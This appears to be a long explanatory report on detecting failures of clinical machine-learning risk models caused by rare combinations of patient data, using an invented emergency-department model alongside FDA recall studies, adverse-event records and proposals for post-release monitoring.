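Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they could read it. A developer can test for such rules by showing clinicians a readable model's weights, curves and grids and asking which of them contradict medical knowledge. If the product is a neural network, the developer can fit a readable model to the same records to see which patterns the network may have learned.

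Inspection by clinicians is better at finding wrong patterns in a model than missing ones. The pneumonia model of 2015 included grids for only ten pairs of inputs, so clinicians could check only those ten interactions. The program selects the pairs that most improve its predictions, and a pair with 20 examples among 100,000 visits would be unlikely to be selected. In the invented additive model, a doctor would see positive weights for low blood pressure, a fast pulse and a beta-blocker. All three look reasonable, and nothing about them shows that the model lacks an interaction.

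Deliberately difficult test cases can check for such gaps directly. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that predict death, including models for intensive care. One method they used was gradient ascent, which changes an input step by step in the direction that raises the output fastest. According to TechTarget, the models that predict death in hospital missed about 66% of potentially fatal injuries. They also raised no alert for dangerously slow breathing or low blood sugar. Models overestimated the risk from moderate injuries and underestimated the risk from severe ones.

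Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) calls the cases "test patients". Test patients avoid much of the problem with covering arrays, because a clinician can be sure that dangerously slow breathing calls for an alert without knowing the exact risk. The reported failures involve severe conditions, some defined by a single abnormal value, so the study is only indirect evidence about rare combinations. But a clinician could write a similar case about a bleeding 24-year-old on a beta-blocker, and the invented model would fail it.

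The main weakness of test cases written by clinicians is that they cover only the dangers clinicians think of. A list of combinations with few patient records could help them think of more. At one minute each, 435 pairs would take about seven hours to review and 4,060 triples about 68 hours. Written cases also cannot check the size of a risk estimate, because clinicians may agree that a patient needs an alert without agreeing whether her risk is 25% or 45%.

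### Refusing to answer for unfamiliar patients

Some faults will remain after all of these tests, so a developer may add a check that stops the software from giving an estimate when a patient is too unlike the training population. The developer can test this check before release by measuring how many patients would get no estimate.

The simplest test checks whether each input lies within the range of the training data. It misses the invented patient because each of her values is within range and only the combination is unusual.

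A joint check could require at least 30 training visits for every triple of a patient's findings. The invented patient's combination has about 20, so the software would withhold her risk estimate. But in the example with thirty independent findings, any three together have only 12 or 13 training visits, so the software would also withhold estimates for everyone with three or more findings, about 19% of patients. In 5,000 visits, that means roughly 940 withheld estimates, of which one involves her combination. Withholding some of the others may also prevent errors, but most would have been good enough, often for the patients with the most findings.

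Real findings tend to occur together, so the true number of refusals could be higher or lower. The software would refuse far fewer patients if it checked only pairs of findings, because two findings that are each present in 5% of visits would occur together by chance in about 250 of the 100,000 training visits. It would still refuse the invented patient, since low blood pressure and a beta-blocker are enough to identify her combination, but it would miss a danger that depends on three facts.

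Many checks combine all the inputs into a single score for how unusual a patient is. With thirty inputs, one unexpected medicine may hardly change that score. Ulmer and colleagues tested two such methods, and both missed most of the clinical groups absent from the training data. Li and colleagues cite similar work on images, in which checks for unfamiliar data missed harmful changes in the mix of patients.

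Bissoto and colleagues suggest that the software refuse to make a prediction when a new patient belongs to a discovered group in which the model's measured performance is poor. It can send these cases to a specialist instead. This should cause fewer unnecessary refusals than a check for rarity, but it protects only patients whose group the search has already found.

An alert system must also show staff when it cannot give an estimate. If it shows nothing, they will see the same screen as for a low-risk patient.

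### Matching the test to the cause

| Cause of the failure | Most suitable test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of findings that interact | Combination counts, the four-way comparison and written cases | Somebody must recognise the danger |
| Combination absent from the training data | Comparison of combination lists, then a joint check in use | Many unnecessary refusals |
| Misleading pattern created by treatment | Clinicians reading the model | They may not see every interaction |
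| Unrecorded shortcut in images, such as a chest drain | Subgroup discovery | The group must be large enough to measure |
| Medical history missing or recorded differently | Flip rates for each combination | The developer must choose the right changes |

Patterns created by treatment, such as the asthma rule, are the hardest to detect automatically. The model's estimates for these patients match the recorded outcomes and may be stable. A group as large as the patients with asthma would also pass a joint check. Only someone who knows how hospitals treat these patients can see the problem.

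For the invented patient, a developer could find the fault without waiting for new patients. The counts would show only 20 visits for low blood pressure with a beta-blocker, and the four-way comparison would give zero. A doctor who knows that beta-blockers slow the pulse would see that zero is wrong. For a new drug whose effect on the pulse nobody had described, the results would be the same, but the doctor would have no reason to question the zero.

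## What do recall and incident records show?

If a developer misses a dangerous combination of patient data before release, the fault might later appear in a recall, a field safety notice or an adverse event report. In US usage, a recall is the removal or correction of a marketed device, and it can be a software update or a warning letter. In Europe and the UK, manufacturers send users a field safety notice to explain a device problem and what to do about it. An adverse event report is sent to a regulator about a death, injury or malfunction in which a device may have played a part.

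Keyword searches of FDA recall entries and of European and UK field safety notices, up to October 2026, found no confirmed case of a learned model failing because of a rare combination of patient data. The searches may have missed a case, because they were not exhaustive and did not cover Swiss notices separately. The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence about how often such failures happen, because public records rarely contain the details needed to identify them.

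### The nearest cases

To confirm a case, an investigator would have to show that a learned model produced the wrong output and that the error depended on a combination of two or more facts about the patient. The investigator would also have to trace the error to a problem in the training data, such as too few similar patients or a misleading pattern. Some public records describe faults that stayed hidden until certain conditions coincided, but they do not meet this standard.

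One of them involves RayStation, a program for planning radiation therapy that can use deep learning to outline structures on a scan. According to Consumer Recalls USA's *RaySearch America Inc recalls Radiation therapy software*, the results were wrong when a user created an outline this way and then applied certain geometric functions, such as expanding or contracting it. A user who relied on the dose calculated for the incorrect outline could have approved an unsuitable treatment plan. However, the entry describes a software bug triggered by a sequence of operations. It does not attribute the error to the model's weights or mention any type of patient at greater risk.

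In another case, combining ordinary images triggered the error. MIM, a program for viewing and measuring medical scans, has a tool that calculates how strongly tissue has taken up a radioactive tracer. GE HealthCare's *SUV Tool Issue on MIM 7.2.0* (2025), a field safety notice, warned that the maximum value could be too high when a user fused two images with different fields of view. A doctor might then misjudge whether a disease was progressing or responding to treatment. The notice describes a problem with the measuring tool, not with a learned model. Similarly, a recall of Philips MRI scanners concerned possible errors in tissue stiffness values when a particular range of image settings was used with another company's algorithm.

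A fault in the Omnipod DASH insulin pump's bolus calculator could cause it to use a glucose reading more than ten minutes old if an alarm interrupted a calculation or the user left the calculator in an unintended way. The patient might then receive too much or too little insulin. The FDA recorded the cause as software design. Because the calculator mishandled a stored value, this fault differs from a rare-combination fault in a learned model, which would receive the right values but weigh them wrongly.

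A recall of Philips heart monitoring software shows how long a serious fault can stay hidden. MedTech Dive reports that over two years the software failed to route some heart recordings correctly, so technicians did not review them. Philips began the recall in November 2024, and the FDA linked it to reports of 109 injuries and two deaths. The fault was in delivering data to technicians, and the available accounts do not trace it to a machine-learning model.

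Outside the recall records, the clinical case closest to this kind of failure is that of the 23-year-old woman who took Bactrim, though the cause of the missed alert remains unconfirmed.

### What the recall studies counted

Four studies matched FDA's list of AI-enabled devices with its recall records. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared the causes of these recalls with those of other device recalls. The other three studies examined either how much manufacturers had disclosed before clearance or whether missing clinical evidence was associated with recalls.

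| Study | Devices | Recalls found |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 cleared from September 1995 to July 2023 | 113 recalls of 40 devices (5.8%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 authorised from 1997 to March 2024 | 162 recalls |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 authorised from November 1995 to August 2024 | 43 devices recalled (4.8%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 on FDA's list in November 2024 | 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%) |

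Roughly one in 20 devices was recalled in each of the three studies that report a share. The recall totals differ more, partly because the researchers counted different things. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of an FDA recall number with a device as a separate recall, so one faulty component used in four devices would count as four recalls even if FDA gave the problem a single number. Ren and colleagues counted each recalled device once, however many recalls it had.

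A few products also have a large effect on the totals. Of the 113 recalls in Lin and colleagues' data, 27 involved one device, and 67 involved the six most often recalled devices. Leaving out one such product could change a total by more than a tenth.

The studies also allowed different amounts of time for recalls to happen. Lin and colleagues looked up recalls in November 2024 for devices cleared by July 2023, so even the newest had been on the market for more than a year. Ren and colleagues ended both their list of devices and their follow-up on 31 August 2024, which left almost no time for problems with the newest devices to emerge. Chen and colleagues analysed only recalls of devices cleared through the 510(k) process.

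All four studies depend on FDA's list. The agency compiled it by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and does not consider it complete. A device whose documents never mention its learned model could be missing from all four studies.

### How soon recalls happen

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls, or 43%, happened within a year of clearance, about double the figure reported for all 510(k) devices. About 3.4% of all the devices studied had at least one recall in their first year.

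The comparison with other devices also needs caution because many AI-enabled devices are new. A device cleared two years before the study could not yet have been recalled in its fifth year, so early recalls will tend to make up a high proportion of recalls in a list with many recent devices. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limited follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall, so more than half of their recalled devices were recalled over a year after authorisation.

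Most early recalls are probably for faults that ordinary use exposes quickly, such as a program that fails to start. A fault that affects 1 visit in 5,000 will probably go unnoticed until the software has been used on many more patients. If the fault appears only when a third uncommon fact is also present, a small hospital may not see its first affected patient for years.

Of the 182 recalls, 108 were still unresolved when Lee and colleagues checked, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

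### Why the recorded causes do not settle the question

Lin and colleagues classed 85 of the 113 recalls (75.2%) as software problems. Their examples include lost scans, flipped images, wrong radiation doses and a program that might open another patient's images when a doctor compared scans. Most of these sound like ordinary programming faults. One device had low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. That could be a fault in a learned model, but the description doesn't include which patients the device missed.

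Chen and colleagues found a lower share of software causes, 46%, but this was still far above the 9% among recalls of all 510(k) devices. They used the root cause recorded for each recall instead of sorting the reasons themselves. For 23% of the AI-related recalls, the recorded cause was that the manufacturer was still investigating. A recall for a software problem still under investigation would count towards Lin and colleagues' 75% but not towards Chen and colleagues' 46%.

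The root causes in recall records come mainly from manufacturers' own investigations, and FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense. Chen and colleagues list 42 root-cause categories across all 510(k) devices, including software design, use error and storage, but none is specific to training data or a model's weights. A manufacturer that traced an error to a rare combination of patient data would probably have to file it under software design, which already includes 68 of the 162 recalls.

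Lee and colleagues grouped 182 recalls by their effects and classed 109 as diagnostic or measurement errors. That category would include both a machine-learning model wrongly indicating that a patient is well and a faulty sensor giving a wrong reading. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

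Some recalls of AI-enabled products do not involve a wrong output from the model. In January 2022, for example, the maker of CARA, a retinal image analysis program, told its only affected customer to stop using one version because some AI features might lack the necessary approval, according to the FDA. RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-2111-2021* (2021) describes another recall, in which Caption Health's heart ultrasound software included unintended video frames in its analysis. The model may have worked correctly on the frames it received.

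Field safety notices add information from outside the United States. Ren and colleagues searched the websites of regulators in 18 countries, including the UK and Switzerland. After removing irrelevant and duplicate results, they had 179 notices about 39 of the 903 devices. They then combined the problem codes from these notices with those from FDA's adverse event reports.

Problems with how people used a device were among the factors most strongly linked to recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a recorded problem of this kind. After adjustment for other differences, the recall rate for these devices was about 3.3 times the rate for devices without one, but the plausible range ran from just under one to almost 11. Ren and colleagues suggest that these problems may arise when a device is used in conditions that differ from those in which it was originally evaluated.

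This classification could also hide a failure caused by a rare combination of patient data. If software underestimated the risk for a bleeding patient on a beta-blocker, the manufacturer might conclude that staff had over-relied on it and record a use problem. None of the 20 codes common enough for Ren and colleagues to analyse describes the kind of patient for whom the device was wrong.

### What adverse event reports add

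An early analysis covered 266 events that people and companies reported to FDA between January 2015 and October 2021, involving 25 devices that researchers could confirm used machine learning. In 218 of the events (82%), the main problem was with the data that the device was supposed to capture or receive. The device captured no data at all in 203 of those 218 events, usually because of a mechanical or equipment failure. The 82% figure therefore does not mainly reflect poor data quality, though it is often read that way.

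One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events, so the results reflect that machine's problems as much as those of machine-learning models. Only 25 events (9%) primarily involved an algorithm error, such as a wrong heart rate, bladder volume or insulin dose. If none of these 25 involved the mammography machine, they made up about 30% of the other 82 events.

Use problems were rarer than device problems but more likely to cause harm. Ten of the 18 use problems harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems, so the risk of harm was about four times as high. In five cases, people having a heart attack used a consumer heart monitor that reported a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect some rhythm disorders but not heart attacks, and at least one person delayed seeking care. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error.

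In those cases, as with the invented emergency patient, a reassuring result appeared at a dangerous moment. But the monitor's result may have been correct, because a heart attack can occur with a normal rhythm. The users expected the device to detect a condition it was not designed to detect. Retraining the model on more examples of normal rhythm would not solve this problem.

Later counts are larger. Lin and colleagues found 489 events for 36 devices by November 2024: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

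These totals do not show that AI-enabled devices became more dangerous, because the number of authorised devices doubled after 2022 and each count used a different method. Lin and colleagues linked events to devices by their clearance numbers. The study of 266 events also searched by manufacturer and device name because few reports were linked to a clearance number. It excluded devices if it could not confirm that they used machine learning. The name of one excluded device returned 11,848 reports, so including that device could have added more events than the rest of the study contained.

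The number of injuries also depends on how they are counted. Under FDA's codes, 25 of the 266 events were injuries and one was a death, but the researchers found harm in 43 when they read the descriptions. Much of this harm was extra X-ray exposure after a failed scan. The codes in Lin and colleagues' data may also understate harm.

### The disputed TruDi and LINQ reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system's software would use machine learning. According to Reuters, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. The agency has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

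Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was inside a patient's head. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull, and in two others a damaged artery allegedly led to a stroke. Both stroke patients have sued, and one alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the system.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where an adverse event occurred. It says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and the system or its AI. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

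The rise from eight reports to at least 100 justifies an investigation, but it can't establish the cause. The figures do not include the number of operations, which may have grown as more hospitals bought the system. The period after the change is also longer, and lawsuits or publicity can prompt people to report more events. To compare the two versions fairly, an investigator would need each version's rate of events per operation among patients with similarly difficult anatomy.

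It is also unclear whether the learned model caused the errors. According to Acclarent, its machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and helps calculate a path between two points chosen by the surgeon. An error in an instrument's displayed position could come from that model, the tracking equipment, or a poor match between the scan and the patient's head. Even if the model was responsible, the public accounts do not link the errors to any particular combination of patient characteristics.

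Medtronic disputes most of the reported failures of its LINQ heart monitors. Doctors implant these devices to record a patient's heart rhythm over long periods, and a deep-learning algorithm helps to filter out false alerts. Reuters found at least 16 reports that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, though none of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the display of data or to user confusion, but declined to explain every episode fully.

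Medtronic acknowledges that the algorithm can misclassify real events. It reported that in 16,301 patients followed for an average of seven months, the second release removed 88.2% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, and kept 99% of true ones. Missing a few real events may be acceptable because the filter saves clinics a lot of review time.

However, the 99% figure is an average, so all of the missed alerts could involve the same unusual rhythm pattern. The one confirmed miss could be such a case or a random error. Finding out which would require the heart recordings and a search for similar patients, and the public accounts include neither.

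### What the records leave out

For the invented emergency patient, an investigator would need a report of her blood pressure, pulse, age and medication list as the model received them. A typical report might record only that the software failed to alert staff to a bleeding patient. That would be true, but it would omit the beta-blocker, and an investigator could not rule out a missing medication record or a faulty blood pressure reading.

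Official entries can be just as brief. According to RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-0583-2026* (2025), DermaSensor, a device that helps doctors assess possible skin cancers, was recalled in 2025 because it might not meet its specifications, which could cause incorrect results or delay a referral. The entry does not specify whether the problem affected all lesions or only some lesions in some patients. In FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Monarch Medical Technologies EndoTool IV* (2019), the stated reason is only that insulin dosing calculations were too high.

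Both of those entries list product versions, but a product version does not necessarily identify the model that produced an output. A device can contain several algorithms, only some of which are learned. One product in the study of 266 events used deep learning to extract the shape of the heart's arteries from a scan, then used equations from physics to estimate the blood flow. If the estimate was wrong, an investigator would have to check both stages with the same version and scan.

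Incident reports often lack the correct answer too. In one report, that product gave values of 0.83 and 0.92 for a patient who had recently had a heart attack, which suggested no significant blood flow problem. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 for one value and 0.74 for the other, and the patient had an emergency procedure. The two results could not both be right, but the report did not record why they differed or whether the first had affected the patient's care.

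Even a patient's outcome does not show whether a program estimated the risk correctly, because some patients whose risk is low still deteriorate.

The FDA warns that adverse event reports often lack detail, that it redacts some information to protect trade secrets, and that several reports may concern the same incident. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports in the early study. They have the technical knowledge to investigate, but they have an interest in the conclusion, and outsiders usually can't repeat the analysis.

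The records also depend on someone noticing a problem. Ren and colleagues found neither an adverse event report nor a field safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. In Lin and colleagues' data, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no linked adverse event. Some reports may have existed but lacked the right device name or number. Even so, manufacturers often seem to learn of faults through their own tests, direct complaints, or other means that leave no public incident report.

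A manufacturer might also correct a fault without a visible recall. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that were not labelled as recalls, so their count would miss an update that improved the estimates for a small group. Software outside device regulation may never enter these databases. The UK regulator publishes a weekly list of field safety notices, but the entries in MHRA's *Field Safety Notices* (2025) give only the manufacturer, product, model and reference number, not the cause, so anyone looking for errors in learned models would have to open the individual notices.

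Researchers who had the data to test learned models have produced much better evidence about them. An independent evaluation found that the first Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly, and a radiologist used new labels to expose the chest-drain shortcut. Both studies compared many outputs with known outcomes, which is not possible with a collection of incident reports.

A hypothetical example shows how easily a rare combination could go unnoticed in such reports. Suppose the emergency model assesses two million visits a year and 3% of patients deteriorate, or 60,000. The model misses 30% of these cases, or 18,000, including about 180 patients with low blood pressure who take a beta-blocker. If staff report 1% of the missed cases, FDA receives 180 reports a year, about two of which involve the combination. Those two reports would reveal the fault only if both mentioned the beta-blocker and somebody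 compared them.

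## How can a manufacturer find such a failure after release?

A manufacturer has to look for a fault in the results from hospitals that use the software, because a few incident reports that nobody compares will not reveal it. How soon the manufacturer finds the fault depends largely on how many hospitals share those results. The invented emergency department model illustrates this. It estimates a 10% risk for young patients who have low blood pressure and a normal pulse and who take a beta-blocker, when their true risk is 45%, so it never alerts staff about them. All figures about this model and its hospitals are invented.

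### One hospital and twenty hospitals

A hospital with 50,000 visits a year sees about ten patients with the combination, and four or five of them deteriorate. If 40 doctors share the work equally, each sees a patient with the combination about once every four years. The model also misses about 450 deteriorating patients a year for various reasons, so the four or five are unlikely to attract attention.

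Suppose the hospital's analysts compare predicted and actual deteriorations for every pair of findings. For the ten patients with the dangerous pair, the model predicts one deterioration, and four or five occur. Thirty yes-or-no inputs form 435 pairs. If each pair had ten patients with a true risk of 10%, five or six pairs would show four or more deteriorations by chance, so the analysts could not tell the dangerous pair from the others.

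Twenty hospitals of this size see about 200 patients a year with the combination. The model predicts that 20 of them will deteriorate, but about 90 do. Chance would rarely change the total by more than eight or nine, so the excess is clear even among 435 pairs. The analysts would not need a full year of data. With 40 patients, a test strict enough to allow for 435 comparisons would detect an excess of this size about 96% of the time. Twenty hospitals see that many patients with the combination in about ten weeks, while one hospital takes four years.

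Pooling data across hospitals works only if the hospitals run the same version of the model and record inputs and outcomes in the same way. If they record medicines differently, for example, the pooled data will mix cases where the model received the record of a patient's beta-blocker with cases where it did not. The hospitals must also share results for patients who did well, because calculating a rate requires them.

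*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes a registry for hospitals that use the same device. Software at each hospital would extract summary figures, and the registry would alert the hospitals and the manufacturer to worrying trends. At a minimum, the hospitals would track false positives and false negatives. The total number of false negatives would not reveal the invented fault, because the combination accounts for only about 90 of the 9,000 missed cases across twenty hospitals.

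To expose such a failure, each hospital would have to send the registry three numbers for every pair of findings: how many patients had both, how many deteriorations the model predicted among them, and how many occurred. The registry could add these up without receiving individual records, although an entry that covers only one or two patients might still identify someone. Coleman and Pencina suggest that the registry could later become a network that analyses individual records. That would make it easier to search for combinations of three or more findings.

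### Where the first signal comes from

| Source | What it can detect | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Harm that staff notice and connect with the software | Often years for a rare combination |
| Overrides | Disagreement between clinicians and the output | Hours or days, if the software records it |
| Outcome audits | Wrong estimates, including those that nobody noticed | Weeks or months, once the outcomes are known |
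| Automatic monitoring | Changes in inputs, outputs or performance | Days to months, but possibly never for a fault present since release |

If staff report 1% of the cases the model misses, twenty hospitals together would send about one report a year involving the combination, and a single hospital would send one about every 22 years. Complaints have an advantage over statistics because the person complaining can describe the patient. A doctor who mentions the beta-blocker may save the investigator months of searching.

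Software can easily record an override when a clinician dismisses an alert, and these records help reveal false alarms. The invented fault is a missing alert, so a doctor who distrusts the low score has nothing to dismiss and just orders a scan or a transfusion. The manufacturer could search for patients who received urgent treatment within a few hours of a low score, which would give a signal before the outcomes are known. The search would also include patients who did not need the treatment, and it would miss those whose doctors trusted the low score.

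Reviewers can also check what happened to a sample of patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses such audits for AI programs that grade clinical text written by other AI programs. Much of its advice should apply to risk scores too. It recommends reviewing a random sample of the cases the grading program did not flag, to estimate how many problems the program misses, and separately analysing a sample of high-risk cases. The reviewers should not know the program's result, because it could influence their judgement. In a study the paper cites, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms.

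The high-risk sample is more useful than a random one for finding the invented fault. A random sample of 500 patients without an alert would probably include nobody with the combination. A hospital that reviewed all ten patients who had the combination in a year would find four or five missed deteriorations. The auditors could use a list of combinations that had few examples in the training data to choose which records to review.

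Overall agreement is a poor measure for such audits, as an example constructed by Abou Mrad and colleagues shows. A program grading 100 notes passes five unsafe ones and rejects five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the program has detected 90% of the unsafe ones, but if only five are unsafe, it has detected none.

### Why monitoring for drift can miss the fault

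Automatic monitoring can cover every patient, but most methods look for change. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, review these methods. Some compare recent inputs with inputs from a reference period. When outcomes are available, a monitoring program can raise an alarm if

current performance < performance in validation − allowed drop

When outcomes are not available, the program can compare the model's outputs from two periods, such as the proportion of patients who receive each prediction.

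Manufacturers have good reason to check whether a model's performance changes after release. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predict death in hospital could remain effective for more than a year but gradually got worse. Another study followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. They continued to rank patients well, but their risk estimates became less accurate.

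The invented fault does not change over time. It lowers the model's accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, as it did during validation, and the model gives patients with the combination the same 10% estimate every year. Guan and colleagues contrast gradual drift with a single abnormal input far outside the training data, such as an extreme laboratory value. A check for such inputs would also miss the 24-year-old, whose values are all ordinary.

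### The case for statistically valid monitoring

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and that a decline in performance may already have harmed patients by the time clinicians notice it. The paper cites a 2024 review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after release. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may monitor their products without saying so in public documents.

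Dolin and colleagues call a method statistically valid if it has explicit guarantees about its error rates under stated assumptions. A test can raise a false alarm about a sound model or miss a real decline, and the manufacturer should know how often to expect each error. If a manufacturer tests a sound model on new data every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tests all 435 pairs of findings at that rate, it should expect about 22 false alarms every month. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false when many tests run at once.

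Most of the tests they propose compare data from before and after release. For example, one test raises an alarm if

performance before release − performance now > allowed drop

Another test records whether each prediction was correct and checks whether the relation between patient data and correctness has changed. It can detect a decline in a small group of patients even if overall performance is stable. Dolin and colleagues also describe searching for the group with the largest decline, which they consider an open problem. A fault present since release causes no decline in any group, so none of these comparisons would reveal it.

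Dolin and colleagues also describe a test that needs no earlier data, because it checks only whether current performance meets a fixed minimum. Suppose the minimum is an alert for 60% of patients who deteriorate. The invented model alerts staff to 70% of them overall, so it passes. If the manufacturer applies the same test to patients with the combination, the model soon fails. A model that met the minimum for these patients would miss n deteriorating patients in a row with a probability of at most

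0.4^n

which is 2.6% for four patients. One hospital sees four such patients in just under a year, and twenty hospitals see them in a little over two weeks. If the manufacturer tests all 435 pairs and wants to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it needs ten such patients, or about six weeks of data from twenty hospitals.

A running total can also reveal the fault. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose cumulative-sum charts, which add up departures from expected performance, to track how often clinicians disagree with a grading program. For a risk model, the manufacturer could count each outcome as 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 otherwise, subtract the predicted risk, and add up the differences. Among patients with the combination, the total would rise by an average of 0.35 per patient and reach about 14 after 40 patients. Among all patients with low blood pressure, it would stay near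 zero, because the model slightly overestimates the risk for those without the combination, which offsets the rise.

All these performance tests require outcomes, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. Dolin and colleagues discuss substitutes such as billing codes and laboratory results, but warn that these can be unreliable. A laboratory result may also be missing because the doctor saw no reason to order the test.

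Experts could also review the cases the model is least certain about, because models often perform badly there. This would probably not help the 24-year-old, because the model's low estimate for her does not look uncertain. A review of cases with few similar training examples would be more likely to include her.

Dolin and colleagues prefer their tests to several alternatives, but some of those alternatives share the tests' weakness. Bayesian change-point detection, for example, estimates when a stream of data changed, but a fault present from the start causes no change to detect. Continual learning, which updates the model as new data arrives, might correct the invented fault without anyone noticing it. But Dolin and colleagues object that it needs frequent outcome labels and that a constantly changing model makes errors harder to trace.

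### How treatment can make a wrong output look right

Even complete outcome data can mislead, because clinicians treat patients after the model makes its estimate. Suppose 100 patients have low blood pressure and a fast pulse. The model correctly estimates that each has a 38% risk of deteriorating and alerts the staff, whose prompt treatment lowers the risk to 8%. About eight patients deteriorate instead of 38. An auditor who looks only at outcomes would count the other 92 alerts as false alarms, although the alerts led to treatment that prevented about 30 deteriorations.

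A wrong low score can look correct for a similar reason. If a doctor ignores the score, recognises that the 24-year-old is bleeding and treats her at once, she will probably recover. Her record then shows a low estimate and a good outcome, so the doctor has little reason to report anything. Twenty hospitals see 200 patients with the combination in a year, and the table shows the effect on them if prompt treatment lowers their risk from 45% to 8%.

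| Share whom doctors treat promptly despite the low score | Deteriorations the model predicts | Deteriorations that occur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 90 |
| Half | 20 | 53 |
| 95% | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the model looks accurate only because doctors do not rely on it. If new staff trusted the score more, more patients would deteriorate. The manufacturer could detect more of these errors by counting urgent treatment as an outcome alongside deterioration. But some patients receive urgent treatment they do not need, so reviewers would have to read the records to judge who had been in danger.

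### Investigating a suspicious case

Suppose a doctor reports that the model rated the 24-year-old as low risk an hour before she collapsed. The manufacturer should first preserve the inputs the model received, the exact model version that processed them, the alert threshold, and any program that converts the hospital's data. This is urgent because hospital records change. If a pharmacist adds a missing beta-blocker to the record the next day, an investigator may wrongly conclude that the model had that information.

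An engineer then runs the same version on the preserved inputs to reproduce the output. In this case, a result of 10% means that the beta-blocker reached the model, while 7.6% means that it did not, and the investigator should look for a problem in the hospital's data. If the result differs from the original output, the engineer may have the wrong version or incomplete inputs.

The next step is to change the inputs, first one at a time and then together.

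| Change to the patient's data | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Remove the beta-blocker | 7.6% |
| Make the blood pressure normal | 2.4% |
| Make the pulse fast | 45% |
| Make the blood pressure normal and remove the beta-blocker | 1.8% |

Changing one input at a time gives results that look reasonable, because low blood pressure, a fast pulse and a beta-blocker each raise the estimated risk. Changing two inputs together reveals the problem, because the four-way comparison for low blood pressure and the beta-blocker again gives zero. Another clue is that the model would have alerted the staff if the patient's pulse had been fast, and a clinician would know that the beta-blocker could have kept it slow.

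These results explain the output but do not prove that it was wrong, so the investigator has to compare predictions with outcomes in similar patients. Defining "similar" too broadly hides the fault. In a million visits, about 30,000 patients have low blood pressure and a normal pulse, and the model predicts their average risk almost correctly. A definition that is too narrow, such as women aged 24 with a systolic pressure of 88 who take the same drug, may match nobody. Adding only the beta-blocker to the broad definition gives about 200 patients, of whom about 90 deteriorated, although the model predicted 20.

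The investigator should include patients who did well but leave out the patient in the original report, because her case suggested which group to examine. If nobody suspected the beta-blocker, subgroup discovery might help find what the missed patients have in common.

Finally, the manufacturer estimates how many patients the fault has affected. After two years at twenty hospitals, about 400 patients have received a wrong estimate and about 180 of them have deteriorated. About 32 would have deteriorated even if every patient had received prompt treatment, so alerts could have prevented at most about 148 deteriorations.

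This estimate is uncertain when the review is small. If the investigator has checked only 40 patients and found 18 deteriorations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 60%, or roughly 120 to 240 deteriorations among the 400 patients. The manufacturer can warn users and start a look-back without waiting for a more exact figure.

### ECRI's reporting scheme

A hospital can also report a suspected error to an organisation other than the manufacturer. ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety non-profit, announced on 25 August that its Problem Reporting Network now includes a pathway for suspected AI errors. The pathway accepts reports of errors that reached a patient and of errors that staff caught before they did. The network, which is free and confidential, has taken reports of problems with medical devices and technology since 1972. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate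 each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to inform manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

ECRI's direct contact with hospitals could help find failures caused by rare combinations of patient data, because an investigator could ask about medicines that the original report did not mention. But ECRI still depends on people noticing errors and reporting them.

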